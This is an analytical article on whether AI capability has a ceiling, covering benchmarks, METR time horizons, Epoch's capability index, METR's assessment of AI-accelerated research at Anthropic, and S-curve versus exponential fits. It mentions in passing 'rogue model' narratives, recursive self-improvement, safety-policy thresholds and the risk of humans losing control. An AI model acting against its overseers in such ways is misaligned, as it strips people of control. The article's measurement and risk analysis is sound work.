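# Whether AI Progress Has a Ceiling, and How Gradual Change Affects Attention to Risk

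## What are the three claims, and what would count as a ceiling?

The debate over a ceiling in artificial intelligence (AI) is about how capable AI systems can become. Capability means what a system can do when given a task, not how many people use it or how it affects them. A ceiling is a level of capability that systems cannot exceed, either in principle or with the resources available. The debate is mostly about large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out long jobs on a computer by themselves.

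Three claims often appear together in this debate:

- The no-ceiling claim: the capability of AI keeps rising and shows no clear upper limit.
- The gradual-change claim: people overlook a change that comes in small steps, or fail to take alarm at it.
- The diversion claim: attention to speculative AI futures reduces attention to the damage that AI does now.

Together, the three claims form a single argument. AI improves year after year, and nothing foreseeable will stop it. Each model is only somewhat better than the one before, so no single release alarms anyone. Journalists and politicians focus on distant scenarios, such as machines that seize power, and overlook how the steady improvement is already affecting people. As a result, society is unprepared for large consequences.

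This argument depends on the public being too calm to react to AI and on public conversation being full of dramatic AI futures. These conditions are in tension, and both can hold only if people associate the drama with imagined machines while the machines they use every day continue to look ordinary.

Many writers defend only part of it. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, an essay on the forum LessWrong written around OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024, linked rapid progress to public inattention. Its author worried that politicians and the public would ignore the progress "because they can't see the improvements first-hand", while companies moved towards automating AI research. This explanation differs slightly from the gradual-change claim, since even a large improvement goes unseen if it is in work that most people never look at. A commentary from the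 Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, made a milder version of the diversion claim, saying that both dystopian and utopian visions of AI can distract from more immediate issues.

Gebru and Bender criticized the attention given to AI progress and doubted the progress itself in *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly "Is superintelligence near?"), a September 2026 opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argued that the press had amplified AI companies' displays of hacking skill and mathematical discovery, that the mathematics was less novel than it looked, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. The point about responsibility would hold even if all the mathematical results were as important as the companies said.

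None of the three claims entails another, so any one of them could be true while the other two are false. The no-ceiling claim would be true alone if AI improved without limit, the public followed each release closely and worried in proportion, and newspapers gave biased hiring software the coverage it deserves. The gradual-change claim would be true alone if AI improved slowly for years and then stopped for good at a ceiling, hardly anyone noticed the improvement, and stories about the far future took no attention from fraud and discrimination. The diversion claim would be true alone if AI had reached a ceiling, people had noticed and correctly weighed every past advance, and speeches about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) kept a scandal over wrongly refused welfare payments off the front page. A graph of rising test scores is therefore evidence about only the no-ceiling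 claim, and a count of headlines is evidence about the diversion claim.

### Noticing, judging and acting

The gradual-change claim covers several different failures. People may not notice that AI has improved. They may notice but judge the improvement harmless or welcome. Or they may judge it dangerous and still do nothing, because no law, vote or decision at work lets them act on that judgement. The story of the frog that dies in slowly warming water is about failing to notice. The LessWrong essay is partly about failing to act. Its author hoped for a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to make governments act, but feared that none would come or that people would ignore it.

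Given this distinction, a poll that finds little worry about AI does not show that people missed the improvement, since they may have seen it and liked it. People can also see the direction of change correctly but misjudge its speed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who follows AI progress professionally, published forecasts for 2026 in January of that year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted that by early March the forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

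### Present harms and existential risk

The diversion claim depends on a distinction between present harms and existential risk. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

Not every case falls clearly on one side of the line. Job loss can fall on both. A translator who has lost clients to a chatbot has suffered a present harm, while a forecast that AI will do nearly all paid work is speculative, and some people fear that such a future would end with humans no longer in control. A newspaper article on AI and employment may cover both in one paragraph. Some speculative futures also threaten nobody's existence, including the utopian ones that the Lowy Institute commentary mentions. Anyone measuring whether one concern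 crowds out the other has to decide how to classify such cases, and the decision can change the result.

### How researchers measure capability

Developers train a language model by having a computer adjust billions of numerical settings in it, at first so that it predicts a vast body of text and later so that it does well at set tasks. Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation this takes. Developers can use compute both in training and afterwards, when the model is answering.

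A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Such models arrived in 2024, and progress sped up on most measures at about that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within the same few months. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more compute to produce answers and relied more on reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

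Most measurement relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Benchmarks, too, favour tasks that are easy to check. *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that evaluators test AI on passing the bar exam and not on practising law, because an exam needs little outside context and has clear right answers. Those features also make a task easy to train on, so benchmark scores may overstate AI's overall ability and could miss a ceiling in some kind of work that is harder to check.

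Two measures are meant to be more general. One is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, have an AI system attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the system would succeed half the time.

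Suppose a small shop's website charges some customers the wrong postage, and a competent freelance programmer who has never seen the site takes two hours to find the fault, fix it and check the result. That is a two-hour task, and an AI system with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing tasks of that difficulty. The two hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the AI runs. The AI may well finish in under half an hour, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Repetition does not make a task longer, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

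The "even chance" is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR compares the human standard to a new hire or outside contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system can take over a professional's working day.

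Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

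The other general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch uses the results of models that have taken several benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher ECI by doing well on the hard ones. This puts two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch set one 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150) and has no maximum. The lack of a maximum comes from how the index is calculated and isn't evidence about AI. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, including that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests.

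### Four meanings of "AI has hit a ceiling"

People who say that AI has hit a ceiling may mean a limit in principle, which no system could exceed however much anyone spent on it. Noughts and crosses has such a limit, because two players who make no mistakes always draw, however intelligent they are. This kind of claim needs an argument from mathematics or physics. Flat test results can't prove it, because someone might still find a better method. A limit on one task also may not apply to others.

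They may instead mean a limit set by resources. Capability would stop growing because chips, electricity, training data or money ran short, though a larger supply would allow more progress. Good evidence for this would be progress that slows when some input stops growing and picks up again when the input does.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI progress has not yet hit a limit of this kind, though most of that evidence comes from a single company. In November METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the doubling as ruling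 out the strongest form of the view that a shortage of compute must hold research back however much work AI contributes, but not the possibility that the shortage will slow research somewhat later.

A plateau is a period in which measured capability stops rising, whether or not a ceiling is the cause. There would be evidence of one if several generations of models scored no better than earlier ones on a test with many tasks still unsolved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "stagnation" for a related condition, in which the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not close to the maximum. The models may have reached the limit of their design, or the test may be too noisy or faulty. The paper cites OpenAI's finding that the checks on many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rejected solutions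 that worked. Scores on such a test can level off well below 100 per cent because of faulty checks rather than any limit in the models. Stagnation can end, for instance when a new kind of system such as the reasoning model arrives.

Finally, the ceiling may be in the test rather than in the models. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems nearly solve it, so their scores no longer show which is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error in the scores, and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Some of the 29 may be cases of stagnation instead, because the rating uses the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score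 and can be high even when all the models do badly. Researchers can check by giving the same models a harder test; if the scores spread out again, the old test was the limit.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* described work on "raising the ceiling of our capabilities measurements". By February, even the enlarged task suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Cotra illustrates the resulting uncertainty with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model with a 20-hour horizon would have been hard to distinguish from one with a 60-hour horizon on that suite, so a threefold improvement could have looked like a plateau.

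METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. One open-ended task was to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, although METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. The best systems still have plenty of room to improve on a task like that, so if their results stopped improving now, it would be a plateau and not saturation.

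## Has AI progress slowed down or sped up?

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading AI companies were gaining less than they had hoped from scaling, their usual way of improving models. Scaling meant building a larger model and using more text and compute in pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The Information reported that OpenAI employees had tried the company's next large model, code-named Orion, and found it a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that "there is no wall".

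Some public test scores from 2024 fit the disappointment. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. In results that Epoch AI collected, Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored 47 per cent, and the August version of GPT-4o scored 49 per cent. But the next source of progress was reasoning models, and OpenAI had released its first two in September, before the newspapers wrote about a wall. These were o1-preview, which scored 50 per cent, and o1-mini, which scored 60 per cent. By July 2025 Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 87 per cent. Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, took OpenAI's o3 as evidence against the wall and argued that progress had become less visible to casual observers, not slower.

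The reports seem to have been right about pre-training but wrong about AI as a whole. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that companies had by then completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without any very large jump in capability. Pre-training was giving smaller returns, and the companies moved their effort to another method.

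### Two expectations that missed

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had earlier thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had still sped up. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

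Cotra's January 2026 forecast missed in the other direction. At the time, the longest horizon on record was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that pace the best model would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the pace might have picked up recently, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

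Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain. The results on individual tasks were harder to dismiss. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

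*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's next update, in November, found that the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, it is at the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January and less than half the March figure. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the correction may have been too large.

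### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested for a speed-up more systematically, using four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five grow steeper over time, and the most extreme reaches infinity on a particular date. For time horizons, the researchers used the logarithm, so a straight line there means a constant doubling time.

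A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores, mainly those from the next six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four ways, in case a burst of minor releases looked like faster progress, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

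Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The two separate lines predicted best overall, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of the other models. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well. The study gives good evidence that progress accelerated, but it doesn't show whether the pace changed once, in 2024, or is still rising. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the study did not test whether progress is nearing a ceiling.

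WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fit its results best. A computer can check WeirdML answers automatically, so easy checking alone does not guarantee a speed-up. Epoch suggests that progress on WeirdML didn't speed up because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not concentrated on in training. The test also possibly missed a real speed-up, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

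The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on those subjects, and reinforcement learning suits them best. Epoch therefore found acceleration in the kinds of work where one would expect the new training methods to help most.

### The doubling time of the time horizon

METR's estimates of how fast the time horizon grows depend on the period and the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend.

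| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old results for the three earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks. But switching to the new tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20 per cent faster, with no change in the models. GPT-5's time horizon, for example, rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others.

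ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much such guesswork matters. METR calculates a task's length from the times of the people who completed it, leaving out those who tried and failed. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the tasks equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

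The scale itself may also have exaggerated the speed-up. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The best models' horizons rose through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of their rapid growth in those years required little improvement in ability. Growth remained rapid afterwards. METR gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) one of 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days.

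For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues used the still longer and more open-ended tasks described earlier. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is much faster than the trend from 2019 and close to the pace of 2025, but slower than the 89 days that METR calculated in January for models released since 2024. The change of tasks calls for caution, but the time horizon suggests that 2026 continued the faster pace of the previous two years and doesn't show a second acceleration.

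### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

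METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The published basis for this is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

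Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would be misleading. 1.4 is the better estimate under the first explanation and 1.9 under the second, but the published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

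It is also uncertain whether the change of pace will last. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that Anthropic might simply have used an unusual amount of compute, in which case later models would fall back towards a slower pace. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit one large step with ordinary progress before and after it, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

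METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. An 80 per cent share would mean that AI's help has added about 70 per cent to Anthropic's old rate of progress if the company is now progressing at 1.9 times that rate, or about 30 per cent if the true figure is 1.4.

Readers outside METR and Anthropic can't check how METR arrived at the share. According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on redacted evidence. It also cautioned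 that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks has the same weakness, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual obstacles. The finding also covers only the next year. Davidson adds that some new methods may work only in larger models, so progress could slow if training compute stopped growing.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the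 redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Every published estimate is above 1, which is some reason to believe in a speed-up there even without considering anything Anthropic redacted. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. A factor of 1.1 would hardly matter, while a factor of 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress in one.

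### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI found in their own work

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, looked for a similar effect in its own progress and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt reported the result in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and to investment in the organisation.

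But in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Recursive self-improvement means that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a growing share of the research and only keeping progress steady. Or the effect may have appeared after Google DeepMind collected its data. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so for now the trend is the better guide to Google's progress.

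OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out a job over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the use of agents.

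The company's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

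The "intern" is capable of work lasting several days but fails at more than half of the tasks lasting an afternoon. This is partly because the definition from September includes human direction, while the figures from November count only what the agents finished alone. A system can also manage some three-day tasks and fail many three-hour ones, just as GPT-5 always succeeded at some of METR's two-hour tasks and always failed at others.

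In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam compared estimates of how long a task agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating METR's results using ECI scores gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real research tasks at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared figures for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

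Much of its size comes from the 80 per cent standard. By OpenAI's count, agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their horizon at 50 per cent must be somewhere near that range. METR's figure at 50 per cent is about a working week, perhaps 10 to 20 times as long. Naam discusses the reply that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. If nobody could have done 15 per cent of them, because a file was missing or the idea could never have worked, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest to score 80 per cent overall. A few impossible tasks can therefore shorten an 80 per cent horizon drastically, while shortening a 50 per cent horizon much less.

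Naam also considers the objections that the ECI may be a poor basis for extrapolating time horizons and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic did report that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic published these unaudited figures within days of filing to go public. Unlike OpenAI, it did not sort the tasks by length.

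Naam is convincing about the gap between benchmark tasks and real ones. METR already bases its human times on how long tasks take someone new to the project, and real research depends on knowing what colleagues tried last month and why it failed. Naam's argument about pace is weaker. Naam shows that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid automation. But four months is a short period, and progress can fall behind a very steep forecast without slowing down. The success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

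Counts of code are a poor substitute for such measurements. The typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a similar eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast. Google DeepMind had AI write most of its production code and measured no significant speed-up.

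### How the answer varies with the kind of work

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and mathematics is the most striking example. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, contains its hardest problems, which resemble research. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

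A test that models master this quickly shows that progress is fast, but it can't show that progress is getting faster. As Ho and colleagues explain, improving models pass too quickly through the range in which a single benchmark can distinguish between them. Longer records, such as the ECI and the time horizon, show that progress on checkable work sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, with no slowdown since. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in late 2025, because the evidence comes mostly from one company's models.

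Progress on open-ended work has been measured for a much shorter time. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' evaluation designs were better than a year earlier but still did not satisfy METR's staff. Two measurements a year apart can show improvement, but not whether it sped up or slowed down. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America.

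In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks with AI not improving at them. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks and is improving quickly at them too. One of the examples is a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Todd's distinction is right, and METR's results on evaluation design are consistent with it. The examples are biased, however, because benchmarks leave out open-ended work that nobody has found a way to score. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

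Almost all the evidence on work inside organisations comes from AI companies, whose staff know these tools unusually well and have a strong incentive to make them succeed. Agents at OpenAI became much more useful during 2026, though they still failed at most of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted alone. Progress at Google DeepMind continued at its earlier rate. Anthropic probably sped up, though outsiders can't tell by how much. None of the three companies reported a slowdown. A hospital or a law firm would need its own records to know whether AI was improving faster at its work, and a benchmark of programming tasks would be a poor substitute.

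## Can a ceiling be seen in the data before it is reached?

A ceiling usually can't be seen in the data until progress is well on its way to it. Growth towards a limit often follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and levels off. Its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, comes at half the height of the ceiling. Long before that point, a curve with a ceiling looks almost the same as one without.

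Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 1 hour and the horizon is doubling every 4 months. It might keep doubling forever, or it might follow a logistic curve towards a ceiling of 100 or 10,000 hours.

| Time from now | No ceiling (exponential) | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 hours | 8.0 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 24 months | 64 hours | 64 hours | 39 hours |
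| 36 months | 512 hours | 487 hours | 84 hours |

The logistic figures come from the formula K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^(t/4)), where K is the ceiling in hours and t is time in months.

After a year, the ceiling of 100 hours makes a difference of only half an hour. After two years the difference is 25 hours, but a ceiling of 10,000 hours still has no visible effect. A logistic curve falls below the exponential by roughly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached, so a system at a tenth of its ceiling is only about a tenth below the exponential.

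METR can't measure horizons nearly that precisely. Its confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range. A proportionally wide interval around an estimate of 39 hours would run from about 15 to about 99 hours, which easily includes the exponential's 64 hours. By the rule of thumb, the exponential would fall outside such an interval only once the system had reached about 60 per cent of its ceiling, after the inflection point.

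A series of models gives more information than a single one. METR (2026) noted in January that comparisons between models have slightly smaller errors than the individual horizon estimates, because the models' results are correlated. But results from the early models provide almost no evidence about a ceiling, because all three curves pass through nearly the same early values. Only results from the newest models can distinguish the curves, and METR measures those models least precisely.

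### Curves that agree about the past

METR fits an exponential trend to its horizons and rejects the logistic curve for two reasons. It has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, though the next few models could change that. It also points out that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning very different ceilings. This instability comes from the method and would exist even if AI were heading for a ceiling. METR therefore has good reason not to publish a ceiling estimated this way, but the lack of an estimate is not evidence that growth is unlimited.

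Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. One had the horizon grow exponentially, two allowed growth to speed up, and the fourth levelled off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. September 2028 was the average date at which the exponential curve reached tasks that take a person a month, and the faster of the accelerating curves reached them in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached them.

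Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the one Moss's starting assumptions implied. A commenter from METR objected that results going back to 2019 might rule out some of the shapes, so Moss added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, though the longer record had a visible kink that a single smooth curve could not follow closely.

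### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that AI progress had probably already passed its inflection point. The University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to an earlier set of models and found an inflection point far in the future.

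A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which in this fit falls on 6 June 2025. The leading models on either side of that date were o3, released in April, and Grok 4, released in July. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for them as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve was therefore at about 1 hour 40 minutes on 6 June, so its ceiling would be about 3 hours 20 minutes.

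METR had already published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That estimate didn't refute the fit, because its confidence interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes, but the estimates for later models did. METR's January 2026 tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by about half, which would move the implied ceiling to around five hours. On those tasks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of Mythos Preview's confidence interval was 8.5 hours. By November, the best models' horizons had reached about a working week.

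### Why the S-curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues also built a more elaborate model that treats base ability and reasoning as separate technologies. Base ability is what a language model can do without reasoning. In their formula, a language model's horizon is proportional to its base ability multiplied by (1 + a reasoning term), and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. They tried S-curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) for the growth of the two parts. They compared all the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the fitted and measured horizons.

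| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't rigorous, even though the single S-curve appears to fit best by a wide margin. They tested each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it, because there were too few to hold any back. Their curves also have more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential, which makes a close fit easier. Finally, the curves were fitted to different targets. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to minimise exactly the error shown in the table, and the three base × reasoning models to predict success and failure on individual tasks, while METR minimised errors in the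 logarithm of the horizon.

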